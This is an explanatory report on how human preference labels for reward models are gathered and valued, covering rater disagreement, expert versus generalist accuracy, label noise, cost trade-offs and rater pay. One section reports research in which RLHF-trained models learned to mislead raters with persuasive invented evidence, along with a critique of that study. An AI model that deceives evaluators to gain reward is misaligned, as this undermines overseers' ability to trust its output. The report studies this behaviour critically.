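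Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict ratings, using combined HelpSteer2 labels. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. When raters disagreed, the gap was 1.22, and when both sides felt strongly, it was 1.34. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards the higher-scoring style almost as hard as if everyone preferred it.

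Zhang and colleagues trained distributional reward models, which predict a spread of opinion. One version gives each answer a mean and a standard deviation, so the difference between two answers' scores has a bell-shaped distribution. The researchers treated a difference of less than 0.5 points as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 points as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. They trained the model to bring the predicted share of each category close to its share of the raters' actual votes.

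Suppose two answers both have a mean of 3 and their scores vary independently:

| Predicted vote | Standard deviation 0.2 for each answer | Standard deviation 1.5 for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | 92% | 19% |
| Slight preference, split evenly between the answers | 8% | 33% |
| Significant preference, split evenly between the answers | Almost 0% | 48% |

An ordinary reward model would give a score gap of zero both to a near tie and to a pair of responses that divides people. The distributional model distinguishes the two, so the developer can drop the divisive pair or handle it differently.

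The extra information doesn't reduce accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this version matched raters' choices 66.4 per cent of the time on MultiPref and 68.4 per cent on HelpSteer2, compared with 66.3 and 68.3 per cent for Bradley-Terry models. However, it identified contested pairs only modestly better than guessing would, and a wide spread doesn't show whether raters disagree about facts or tastes.

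### Should the expert's preference count, or the user's?

The case for expert raters is that users can't object to harm they don't see. A patient may like a reassuring answer about simvastatin until muscle damage begins. The lay raters who judged emotional-support replies missed two in five of those that endorsed the writer's one-sided view. In mental health, the effects may take months to appear, but a clinician has at least seen how similar cases turned out.

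This argument is weaker where experts can't predict the outcome either. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgments of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance. They also point out that patients, carers and peer-support workers know things about mental health care that psychiatrists may not, and that relying on clinicians alone only decides which group defines a correct reply. Safety policies affect people who are not on the panel. A strict policy could cut short a conversation with someone who has no other support, and a lenient one could fail someone in acute crisis.

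Letting users decide doesn't produce a single answer either. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the same replies as less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings wrote slightly less toxic text. A simple majority of users can therefore override a group that a reply harms more. Ali and colleagues argue that expert knowledge should support broad participation rather than replace it.

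What a disagreement between experts means depends largely on whether it is about values or consequences. Psychiatrist B believes that cold replies drive people away, which a trial could test. A trial could also test whether reminding users that they are talking to an AI makes them more likely to seek professional help. Jafari and colleagues call the conflict over boundaries irreducible, but they didn't measure how the replies affected users. Such evidence might bring A and C closer together. If they still disagreed, perhaps because C thinks users are owed the reminder whatever its effect, a medical qualification would not settle the matter, just as a writing degree doesn't settle which readers a model's fiction should please.

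### Remedies for different kinds of disagreement

Clearer prompts help when raters are guessing at what the user wanted. But real users will keep writing vague prompts, so the training data also needs some vague prompts where raters reward sensible responses, such as clarifying questions. Automated evaluation can undervalue these questions. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to answers that asked for clarification.

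Narrower criteria can separate a factual question from a question of principle. Any rater can check whether a reply says it comes from an AI, which leaves the psychiatrists to argue only about whether it should. But splitting a criterion doesn't guarantee that raters will judge the parts separately. The psychiatrists' scores for severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, so the psychiatrists hardly distinguished between the two.

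Developers can also keep every rater's judgment instead of reducing each pair to one label. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings handled in different ways. Toxicity, as scored by an AI judge, fell by 0.242 when they kept all the ratings, 0.229 when they averaged them, 0.158 when they used the majority rating and 0.039 when they used only unanimous ratings.

One study concludes that disagreement carries useful information, but the sets of ratings it compared also differed in size. Raters differed on about 85 per cent of the replies, so the unanimous set was very small. Averaging did about as well as keeping all the ratings, even though it removes the record of who disagreed. The benefit over majority voting may therefore come more from preserving how strongly raters felt overall than from preserving minority views.

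Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their clinical outlook before they start rating, and storing it with their ratings. The developer of a crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits that service. This is much harder for a general chatbot, because its developer doesn't know whether the next user is in crisis or just curious.

When experts disagree about something that someone has to decide, such as when to refuse a request or how often to mention that the user is talking to an AI, the developer can state a policy. Raters then pick the answer that follows the policy rather than the one they think is better, and psychiatrists who dislike the policy can still agree on which answer follows it. Their agreement isn't evidence that the policy is wise, so the developer should publish it and say whose views shaped it.

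Automated judges need the same policy. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused. The judge always preferred the model that complied, so a developer who had chosen to refuse such requests would have lost marks.

In a two-tier pipeline, the simplest precaution is to have a second expert judge a sample of the adjudicated pairs without seeing the first expert's decision. If experts often disagree in a subject, the developer should find out why before treating a single expert's choice there as the correct label.

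## Do expert labels make a better reward model?

Expert labels help a developer only if they improve the reward model trained on them. The model learns from thousands of comparisons, so correcting a few labels may make no visible difference, while a small bias shared by most raters can shift every score.

### Random errors and shared errors

The usual model of rater error, which *ROPO* (2024) sets out formally, is a random flip. Each label is wrong with the same probability, η (eta), whatever the pair. If raters who never slipped would choose A with probability P, the labels in the dataset favour A with probability

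η + (1 − 2η) × P

When η is 0.2, a preference of 90 per cent appears in the data as 74 per cent, and the best-fitting score gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.05. The better answer still scores higher as long as η is below one half. A developer can make up for the weaker signal by collecting more comparisons. For close pairs, the number needed grows by a factor of roughly 1 / (1 − 2η)², which is 2.8 when η is 0.2 and 25 when η is 0.4.

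Shared errors have a different effect. Suppose a reward model can detect only whether an answer is correct and whether it is the longer of the two. Exactly one answer in each pair is correct, and it is the longer one half the time. The last two columns show how many points being correct and being longer each add to an answer's best-fitting Bradley-Terry score.

| Raters | Choose the correct answer when it is longer | Choose it when it is shorter | Overall error rate | Points for being correct | Points for being longer |
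|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 77.5% | 77.5% | 22.5% | 1.24 | 0 |
| Swayed by length | 95% | 60% | 22.5% | 1.67 | 1.27 |
| Strongly swayed by length | 95% | 40% | 32.5% | 1.27 | 1.67 |

The careless raters and those swayed by length make the same number of mistakes. But after training on the second group's labels, a chatbot can gain 1.27 points by writing more, whether or not its answer is right. With the third group, a longer wrong answer scores 0.4 points higher than a shorter correct one. Collecting more labels from the same raters would only make these estimates more precise.

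An expert who isn't misled by a response's length or fluency can be more useful than the overall error rate suggests. Extra generalist labels would also reduce the kind of error that an expert avoids just by being more careful.

### Experiments with added noise

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of random label errors by adding them on purpose. They treated the scores of a large reward model as the truth, generated labels from them and corrupted a chosen share. They then trained a small language model on the labels by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model. They measured how often the large reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than the untrained model's.

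At error rates below 30 per cent, each extra 10 points of error lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45 per cent of the labels were wrong. On these figures, better raters would help most where generalists are close to guessing. But the errors in the experiment were spread over the whole dataset, whereas routing would correct errors only in the part sent to experts.

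Gao, Alon and Metzler conclude that the rate of label errors matters more than their type. They tested three types: labels flipped at random, labels flipped more often on close pairs, and labels flipped by random error in the scores. None of these systematically favours a feature such as length, so the conclusion doesn't cover biases that raters share.

They also put crowdworkers' error rate at 19 to 37 per cent, citing the MT-Bench study, but those figures match that study's rates of disagreement between human raters. The disagreement rate overstates the error rate, because when two raters choose opposite answers, only one of them can be wrong.

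In a second experiment with DPO, reported in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), accuracy at identifying the preferred answer fell similarly, from 63.6 to 55.2 per cent, as the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 40 per cent. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes a test with separate reward models, trained with up to 35 per cent of labels flipped, and suggests that such noise may help explain how models learn from real people.

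Careful generalists can reduce random error without specialist knowledge. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes estimating how attentive users are from how often they prefer the response from the stronger of two models, then training only on the attentive users' labels. This would remove users who click at random but keep attentive users who believe a well-written false answer, especially if the stronger model wrote it.

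Mixing raters with different standards can also harm a reward model. *PrefMoE* (2026) reports tests on simulated movement that kept the number of comparisons fixed while increasing the pool from 10 to 100 raters. One existing reward model got much worse as the pool brought in more conflicting criteria, while a design in which separate parts of the network specialise in different preferences hardly changed. A developer who combines expert and generalist labels on fiction, where the two groups want different things, might face the same problem.

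Keeping every rater's label doesn't necessarily make a reward model less confident about such conflicts. Zhang and colleagues found that models were still overconfident on pairs that divided raters even when they trained the models on each rater's label as a separate example, so a lone expert's dissent could have little effect.

### What HelpSteer3's reward models show

The best-known results for reward models trained partly on specialist labels come from HelpSteer3-Preference, in which specialists and generalists rated different comparisons. Wang and colleagues report scores of 82.4 per cent on RM-Bench and 73.7 per cent on JudgeBench, about 10 points above the previous best. Both benchmarks measure how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. RM-Bench includes answers with small planted errors and varies their length and formatting. JudgeBench tests knowledge,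 reasoning, mathematics and code.

The headline score of 82.4 comes from a model trained only on the Multilingual subset, whose raters qualified by fluency in a language. The 73.7 comes from a different model, trained on the General, STEM and Code subsets. All the models below started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The counts include tied pairs, which the team left out of training.

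| Training data | Comparisons | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference (older dataset) | 9,125 | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| General only | 18,638 | 77.1 | 69.7 |
| STEM only | 4,918 | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| Code only | 8,857 | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| Multilingual only | 8,063 | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| General, STEM and Code | 32,413 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| All four subsets | 40,476 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| All except General | 21,838 | 77.2 | 70.3 |
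| All except STEM | 35,558 | 77.1 | 70.3 |
| All except Code | 31,619 | 76.6 | 70.9 |

The older dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, accounts for much of the improvement. The previous best models had only 8 and 27 billion parameters and scored 70.1 on RM-Bench and 64.3 on JudgeBench. Training the larger model on HelpSteer2-Preference alone raised the scores to 77.3 and 68.6. The new data added about five points on each benchmark, and only when the team picked the best combination of subsets for that benchmark.

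The STEM subset did about as well as the General one with roughly a quarter as many comparisons. The extra generalist labels may simply have added little, since HelpSteer2-Preference also matched the General subset with half as many comparisons. The STEM result therefore doesn't show that each specialist label is worth several generalist ones. Leaving General out of the full dataset changed the scores by almost exactly as much as leaving out STEM. The published JudgeBench scores also imply a test of 350 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about five points.

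The Code results suggest that the value of expert labels depends on what the experts are asked to judge. The Code model, trained only on software engineers' labels, scored 54.8 per cent on JudgeBench's coding section, against 59.5 per cent for the model trained on generalists' labels, a difference of only two pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks reward only correct code, whereas their guidelines also told the engineers to consider comments and coding style. On RM-Bench's hard setting, where the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, the Code model scored 52.2 per cent, close to guessing.

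Answer length also explains much of the Multilingual model's lead. When both answers were short, the Multilingual model and the English model, which was trained on the General, STEM and Code subsets, each chose the correct answer about 85 per cent of the time. When the wrong answer was long, accuracy fell to 78 per cent for the Multilingual model and 60 per cent for the English model. Using specialists for STEM and Code did not prevent this bias towards long answers, and some of their instructions may have encouraged it.

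None of these comparisons isolates the effect of expertise, because the subsets differ in much more than their raters' qualifications. The new dataset also has longer conversations than HelpSteer2-Preference and answers from more recent models. A developer would need generalist labels on the same STEM pairs to measure the effect of the raters' degrees.

Scores on reward-model benchmarks don't reliably predict how good the resulting chatbot will be. Wang and colleagues trained the same chatbot with three different reward models. Before this training, it scored 62.4 on Arena Hard, a test made from difficult user requests. It reached 87.0 with the English reward model, 80.7 with an older NVIDIA model that scores only 70.7 on RM-Bench, and 69.8 with the Multilingual model. Each run used prompts from its reward model's training set, so the different prompts may also have affected the results.

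Methods that don't rely on raters' credentials can reach similar benchmark scores. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 82.6 on RM-Bench and 73.4 on JudgeBench for a single 8-billion-parameter model. They trained their models on 26 million pairs, using language models guided by human-verified examples to label pairs at scale. Their human raters had to check facts with a search engine and could use AI assistants, which the HelpSteer3 guidelines prohibited.

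### Can a model learn from the hardest pairs?

Correct labels on difficult pairs may not help if the model can't learn what makes one answer better. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that very difficult pairs can even make a model worse. They measured difficulty by training a model on half the data, checking how badly it predicted the labels on the other half, and averaging over three such runs. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did better when trained by DPO on the easiest 50 or 60 per cent of pairs than on all of them.

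On one public dataset, using the easiest half of the pairs raised a Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 15.1 to 27.1 per cent. Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. On a second dataset, a model with 3 billion parameters did best with the easiest 64 per cent of pairs, while one with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81 per cent. Gao, Li and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed a small model's capacity.

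The researchers doubt that wrong labels are the main cause, because reversing the labels on the hardest 40 per cent of pairs did not help. But reversing every label would help only if most of them were wrong. If half were wrong, it would leave just as many errors. The researchers also used a reward model to find and reverse suspect labels, with little benefit. However, a reward model can miss errors that match its own biases. Neither test shows what would happen if a knowledgeable person corrected the labels one at a time.

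Filtering out difficult pairs could also remove an expert's corrections. Suppose a model trained on generalists' votes gives the correct warning about simvastatin a 20 per cent chance of being preferred to the false reassurance. If the pharmacist chooses the warning, the penalty for that pair is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If a generalist chooses the reassurance, the penalty is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. A filter that keeps the pairs with the lowest penalties would keep the generalist's mistake and might discard the pharmacist's correction.

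Difficulty for a model also differs from difficulty for a rater. *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DPO learns poorly from pairs whose answers are hard to tell apart, which would include near ties where an expert has little to add. But a difference that raters struggle to see may be easy for a model to learn from correct labels, if the model already has the relevant knowledge. The study of biomedical abstracts offers some support for this, since expert labels improved the tagging program more on the hardest abstracts than on random ones.

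A small reward model that hasn't learned about drug interactions might learn the wrong pattern from the pharmacist's label, such as that short, stern answers are better. A larger one might connect the label with what it learned about the two drugs before preference training. The result for models of 3 to 14 billion parameters suggests that size matters, but Gao, Li and colleagues tested only DPO, so it is uncertain whether a separate reward model would have the same limits.

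### When training makes mistakes more convincing

A faulty reward can change the chatbot's answers in ways that make later ratings less accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with models that are now old. On a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. On a programming task, another model wrote Python programs.

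For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated the judgments of people who had evaluated arguments of this kind without a time limit, and the other was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, the reward depended on whether a program passed the problem's two simplest tests. After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten computing students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers used these judgments only to measure the effect of training.

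| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more of the models' answers after training, although hardly more of them were correct. The reading model's wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more persuasive invented evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers instead, raters were misled much less. This suggests that a more accurate reward reduces the problem. However, the study did not compare raters of different skill, so it doesn't show that expert labels would have the same effect.

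Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, and their findings cast serious doubt on the reading results. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could score arguments only on whether they sounded right. The code also cut the passages so short during training that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer.

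Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and they saw no sign of reward rising while accuracy fell. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

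The corrected experiment is also relevant to expert labels. A pharmacist can consult a drug reference before choosing an answer, but an ordinary reward model receives only the prompt and the answers. If it hasn't learned about the drug interaction, it is in much the same position as the reading model's judge, and even a perfectly accurate label may not be enough.

### The missing head-to-head experiment

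No published experiment appears to have trained one reward model on expert labels and another on generalist labels for the same comparisons. The MultiPref dataset has the labels needed for a first attempt. According to *ResponseRank*, each of the dataset's 10,461 comparisons has labels from two crowdworkers and two experts with graduate degrees in a relevant field. The training runs in that paper draw one of the four labels at random, so they don't separate experts from crowdworkers.

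A useful experiment would work like this:

1. Train reward models from the same starting point on the same pairs, changing only whose labels they use. Repeat each run several times to measure chance variation.
2. Treat ties and disputed pairs identically in both sets. Dropping a pair only where generalists disagree would change the questions as well as the raters.
3. Add a mixed set with expert labels on the pairs that triage selects, and another with the same number of expert labels on random pairs. This would separate the value of expertise from the value of routing.
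4. Test the models on answers that someone can check by running code or consulting a reliable source. If experts from the same pool wrote the answer key, the expert-trained model would have an unfair advantage.
5. Repeat the comparison with small and large models to see whether size limits what they learn from expert labels.
6. Use each reward model to train a chatbot and check the accuracy of the chatbot's answers.

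The test would need to be larger than JudgeBench. If two reward models differed on 10 per cent of the pairs, the test would need about 2,000 pairs to reliably detect a two-point difference in accuracy. MultiPref's official labels would be a poor answer key, because they come from a majority vote that includes the same experts and crowdworkers.

MultiPref may also contain too few hidden differences. If the sample that Zhang and colleagues read is typical, factual or other errors contributed to disagreement on only about 570 of its comparisons. Finding no difference between expert and generalist labels on MultiPref could therefore just mean that taste decided most of the pairs. To find out whether pharmacists' labels make a reward model safer on drug questions, researchers would have to collect labels from both pharmacists and generalists on a large set of those questions.

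## When is an expert's judgment worth its price?

Without a head-to-head experiment, nobody can say how much a reward model improves per dollar spent on experts. But a developer who can estimate both groups' accuracy can calculate the highest price at which one expert is a better buy than several generalists. That price depends heavily on how close the generalists' accuracy is to chance.

### The break-even rule

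Count a vote for the better answer as +1 and a vote for the worse one as −1. A rater with label accuracy p then averages p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This is 0.2 for a rater who is right 60 per cent of the time and 0.6 for one who is right 80 per cent of the time. By luck, the average of n votes varies around that figure by roughly 1/√n. For the signal to exceed the luck by a fixed margin, √n × (2p − 1) has to reach a fixed value, so the number of votes needed is proportional to

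1 / (2p − 1)²

If generalists have accuracy p_g and experts have accuracy p_e, one expert label is worth about

((2p_e − 1) / (2p_g − 1))²

generalist labels. On hard pairs, where a generalist might be right 60 per cent of the time and an expert 80 per cent, the expert is worth up to nine times the price. On easy pairs, with accuracies of 85 and 90 per cent, the expert is worth only about 1.3 times the price.

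| Generalist accuracy | Expert right 70% of the time | Expert right 80% | Expert right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 16 | 36 | 64 |
| 60% | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 70% | 1 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 1 | 1.8 |

The same factor appears in research on different problems. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) proved in *Provably Robust DPO* that when a share η of preference labels is flipped at random, the trained model's shortfall grows no faster than (1 / (1 − 2η)) × √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of parameters the model has to learn. If p = 1 − η is the share of labels left unflipped, then 1 − 2η equals 2p − 1, and keeping the limit the same as with no flipped labels takes 1 / (2p − 1)² times as many comparisons.

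In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) found that when raters vary in reliability, the number of votes each question needs is proportional to 1/q. Here q is the average of (2p − 1)² across the crowd, and p is a rater's probability of being right. If a quarter of the raters are always right and the rest guess, q is 0.25. If every rater is right 62.5 per cent of the time, the crowd's average accuracy is the same but q is 0.0625. The mixed crowd needs a quarter as many votes because an algorithm can compare raters' answers and give more weight to the reliable raters.

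The rule is only approximate because it ignores the fact that accurate raters' votes vary less than inaccurate raters' votes. Allowing for this raises the 9 in one example to 13.5 and the 1.3 in the other to about 1.9. Matching an expert on a single pair takes even more generalists. If generalists vote independently and are each right 60 per cent of the time, it takes 17 of them for the majority to be right as often as one expert who is right 80 per cent of the time.

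A more serious problem is that squaring removes the minus sign. Generalists who are right about simvastatin only 20 per cent of the time get a value of (−0.6)², or 0.36, the same as an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time. Karger and colleagues therefore assume that raters are right more often than wrong on average. The rule also doesn't help with near ties. *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016) extends the theory to questions of varying difficulty, and describes an ambiguous question as one that even a perfect worker might label either way.

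### A worked budget

In this hypothetical case, a developer has 10,000 comparisons, of which 20 per cent are hard. As above, generalists are 60 per cent accurate on hard pairs and 85 per cent on easy ones, while experts are 80 per cent accurate on hard pairs and 90 per cent on easy ones. An expert label costs as much as five generalist labels, and raters' errors are independent.

| Plan | Cost in generalist labels | Correct labels | Extra cost per point gained |
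|---|---|---|---|
| One generalist on every pair | 10,000 | 80.0% | |
| One expert on every pair | 50,000 | 88.0% | 5,000 |
| Experts on all 2,000 hard pairs | 18,000 | 84.0% | 2,000 |
| Experts on 2,000 pairs, including 60% of the hard ones | 18,000 | 82.8% | 2,900 |
| Experts on 2,000 random pairs | 18,000 | 81.6% | 5,000 |
| Five generalists on each hard pair | 18,000 | 81.7% | 4,800 |

In the fourth plan, triage sends experts 1,200 hard pairs and 800 easy ones. Their judgments add 240 correct labels on the hard pairs and 40 on the easy ones, which raises accuracy by 2.8 points. Random routing costs as much per point of accuracy gained as hiring experts for every pair, so all the savings come from triage.

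It may be optimistic to expect to catch 60 per cent of the hard pairs. A predictor with an AUC of 0.58, the best result from surface features on HealthBench, would catch about a quarter of them and raise accuracy to about 81.8 per cent. A predictor with an AUC of 0.78, the result for the retinal photographs, would catch about half and raise accuracy to 82.5 per cent.

For the same money, five generalist votes on each hard pair improve accuracy much less than one expert vote, as the break-even rule predicts. But extra generalist votes help more on easy pairs, where a majority of three is right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for a single generalist. On hard pairs, a majority of three raises accuracy only from 60 to 65 per cent.

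A better way to use generalists is to get a second vote on randomly chosen pairs, and a third only when the first two differ. The extra 8,000 labels would cover about 6,150 pairs and raise accuracy to 85.0 per cent. This requires no triage and gives higher accuracy than perfect routing to experts.

However, nearly all of that improvement is on easy pairs like the party invitation. Accuracy on hard pairs rises only from 60 to 63 per cent, whereas experts would raise it to 80 per cent. The choice therefore depends on how much worse it is to mislabel a hard pair than an easy one. Perfect routing does less damage overall if an error on a hard pair is at least 1.3 times as harmful as one on an easy pair. If triage catches only 60 per cent of the hard pairs, the threshold is 2.2 times, which an error about drug advice would easily exceed.

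### What shared errors do to extra votes

The budget also overstates the benefit of repeated votes because it assumes that every hard pair is equally hard. Generalists could average 60 per cent accuracy by being nearly always right about some hard pairs and usually wrong about others. The table shows what five votes on each hard pair would achieve in that case.

| Generalists' accuracy across the hard pairs | One vote | Majority of five | Accuracy on all 10,000 pairs |
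|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every pair | 60% | 68% | 81.7% |
| 75% on half, 45% on half | 60% | 65% | 81.0% |
| 90% on half, 30% on half | 60% | 58% | 79.5% |
| 100% on six-tenths, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% | 80.0% |

In the third row, the developer collects 8,000 more labels than in the all-generalist plan and gets a slightly less accurate dataset. Voting makes the labels more accurate on pairs that most generalists get right and less accurate on the others. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, use a case like the last row to show that majority voting can have no benefit. Additional votes on easy pairs would also help less if generalists made some of the same mistakes on them.

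On the hard pairs in the invented case, a majority vote of two generalists and one expert would be right 74 per cent of the time, less often than the expert alone. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) works out the special case of three raters whose accuracies are evenly spaced. With accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 per cent, for example, the majority is right 78.8 per cent of the time, so the developer would do slightly better to use only the best rater's label.

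### More labels per pair or more pairs?

A developer with money for another label can spend it on relabelling an existing comparison or labelling a new one. Sheng and colleagues tested this choice on 12 standard datasets by training decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, on labels that each had a fixed chance of being correct. On the mushroom dataset, relabelling 100 existing examples was better than labelling new ones when labels were right 60 per cent of the time. Labelling new examples was better when labels were right 80 per cent of the time and there were 50 examples to start with. The results on the other datasets were similar.

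Collecting several labels per item is more worthwhile when the items themselves are expensive. When an unlabelled item cost three times as much as a label and labels were right 60 per cent of the time, five labels per item did better than one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. In preference data, the expensive item would be the prompt, since a model can write two answers cheaply. Real questions from patients about their medicines, for example, may be scarce enough to justify several labels each.

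Sheng and colleagues found that relabelling the items with the most evenly split votes eventually did worse than relabelling every item in turn. When labels are often wrong, votes stay split however many the developer buys, so a few items absorb most of the budget. If each vote is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority on an item split 600 to 400 is almost certainly right, yet the procedure would keep choosing that item. Like escalation, it also misses items on which the first few votes agreed and were wrong.

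Their best method combined the estimated chance that the majority label is wrong, given the number of votes on each side, with the uncertainty of a model trained on the data so far. It averaged 79.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 73.7 per cent for relabelling items in turn. The simulated errors were independent and every item was equally hard, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would find errors that raters share.

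Newer evidence tends to support labeling new items over relabeling the same ones. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2021 study which found that, with realistic label errors, single labels on more items work better than repeated labels for fine-tuning modern language models. Their own work covers testing rather than training, and proves that, with a large enough budget, the best way to tell which of two classifiers is more accurate is to collect one label each on as many items as possible.

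Readers can check part of their reasoning by hand. With label accuracy p, the measured gap between two classifiers shrinks to 2p − 1 times the true gap. Taking the majority of three labels multiplies that factor by at most 1.5. Spending the same money on three times as many items divides the random variation by √3, or about 1.73, which is always a larger gain. By the same calculation, experts who charge five times as much have to multiply the factor by more than √5, or about 2.24, to be worth their price. In the invented case, they multiply it by 3 on hard pairs but only by 1.14 on easy ones, so a developer comparing two reward models should pay for experts only on the hard part of the test.

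The proof has exceptions, including expensive items and errors that systematically favour the worse classifier. Dorner and Hardt consider such errors unusual, but they could easily occur with reward models. If generalists prefer fluent falsehoods and one of the models also scores them highly, the generalists' labels would favour that model, and a larger test would make the wrong result look more certain.

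The best mix of cheap and expensive labels also depends on the size of the budget. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on classification tasks. They could buy correct labels at a price of 1 or weaker labels at 0.1, and the model trained on the weak labels first. These are the best results for each budget, averaged over three tasks:

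| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% | 60% |
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

The break-even rule gives the same answer at every budget because it assumes that errors keep averaging out. In this experiment, adding more weak labels eventually stopped helping much, probably because they repeated the same mistakes. The weak labels came from a much smaller language model, so the crossover points may be quite different for human raters. In a further test, larger models needed fewer labels to learn a task, which favours quality over quantity. Together, these findings suggest that expert labels make most sense for a developer who already has plenty of generalist data and a large model.

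### What raters earn and what a comparison costs

Most published pay rates for experts come from news reports about Mercor. Its specialists earn more than $95 an hour on average and up to $375 in radiology, according to Infobae, which cites the Financial Times. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* gives top rates of $250 an hour for dermatologists and $150 for poets.

Comparable figures for generalists are harder to find. Mint describes a woman who studied video editing and earns up to $45 an hour captioning clips and rating AI-generated videos, and 凤凰网 mentions copywriting work starting at $45 an hour. These rates are probably high for work that needs no credential. The general readers in the fiction study earned about $15 an hour. On these figures, the average expert earns two to six times as much per hour as a generalist, and a radiologist up to 25 times as much.

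The price of a comparison also depends on how long it takes, which researchers seldom publish. The graduate students who rechecked Chatbot Arena votes took three to five minutes per pair, including looking up facts. At $95 an hour, a four-minute expert judgment costs $6.33. A generalist paid $15 an hour who also takes four minutes costs $1 per label, so an expert judgment worth nine generalist labels is worth its price. If the generalist takes only one minute, each label costs 25 cents. The expert judgment is then 25 times as expensive and no longer worth its price, unless the faster labels are less accurate.

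The most expensive specialists are worth their price only if they are much more accurate than generalists. If both take the same time, a radiologist who is paid $375 an hour and is right 95 per cent of the time is worth hiring only where generalists paid $15 an hour are right less than 59 per cent of the time. Generalist accuracy that low is plausible for reading scans but not for most questions about health.

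Developers pay more than these wages because the broker takes a share. Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $1.5 billion a year, while Mercor's annualised gross revenue was about $2 billion in June 2026. If the two figures are comparable, clients pay roughly a third more than the workers receive.

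Paying the same people more doesn't necessarily produce better labels. Karger and colleagues cite research in which higher pay on a crowdsourcing site led workers to work faster but not to give better answers, apparently because workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more.

### Why expert labels arrive slowly

Money alone may not get hard comparisons labelled in time, because most experts do this work part-time. Dividing $4 million a day among 30,000 contractors gives an average of about $133 each, or 1.4 hours of work at $95 an hour. In a survey that Scale AI commissioned from Oxford Economics, reported by Infobae, 94 per cent of people who train AI systems also had other work or were studying.

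The 2,000 hard pairs in the hypothetical case would take 133 hours at four minutes each. One pharmacist working 1.4 hours a day would need 95 days, and by then the developer may have replaced the model that wrote the answers. Twenty pharmacists would need about five days, but the developer would have to find them and have enough work to keep them.

Work for raters tends to come in bursts. Bianet interviewed a communications specialist whose project tripled its workforce, cut the time allowed for each task, and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. New tasks disappeared within seconds. Her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks, while she spent unpaid hours refreshing the page. Another worker's project ended without notice after two years. A woman interviewed by 凤凰网 lost her first project two days after starting it, and her next offer came with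 45 minutes' notice of a Sunday evening training session.

Recruiting too many raters gets comparisons labelled quickly because raters are already waiting when work arrives, usually without pay. Companies may eventually have to pay for that time. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid time in queues, according to Bianet. If an expert is paid for an hour of waiting for every hour of rating, each label costs twice as much. In the invented case, the price of an expert label would rise from five generalist labels to ten, more than the nine it is worth on hard pairs.

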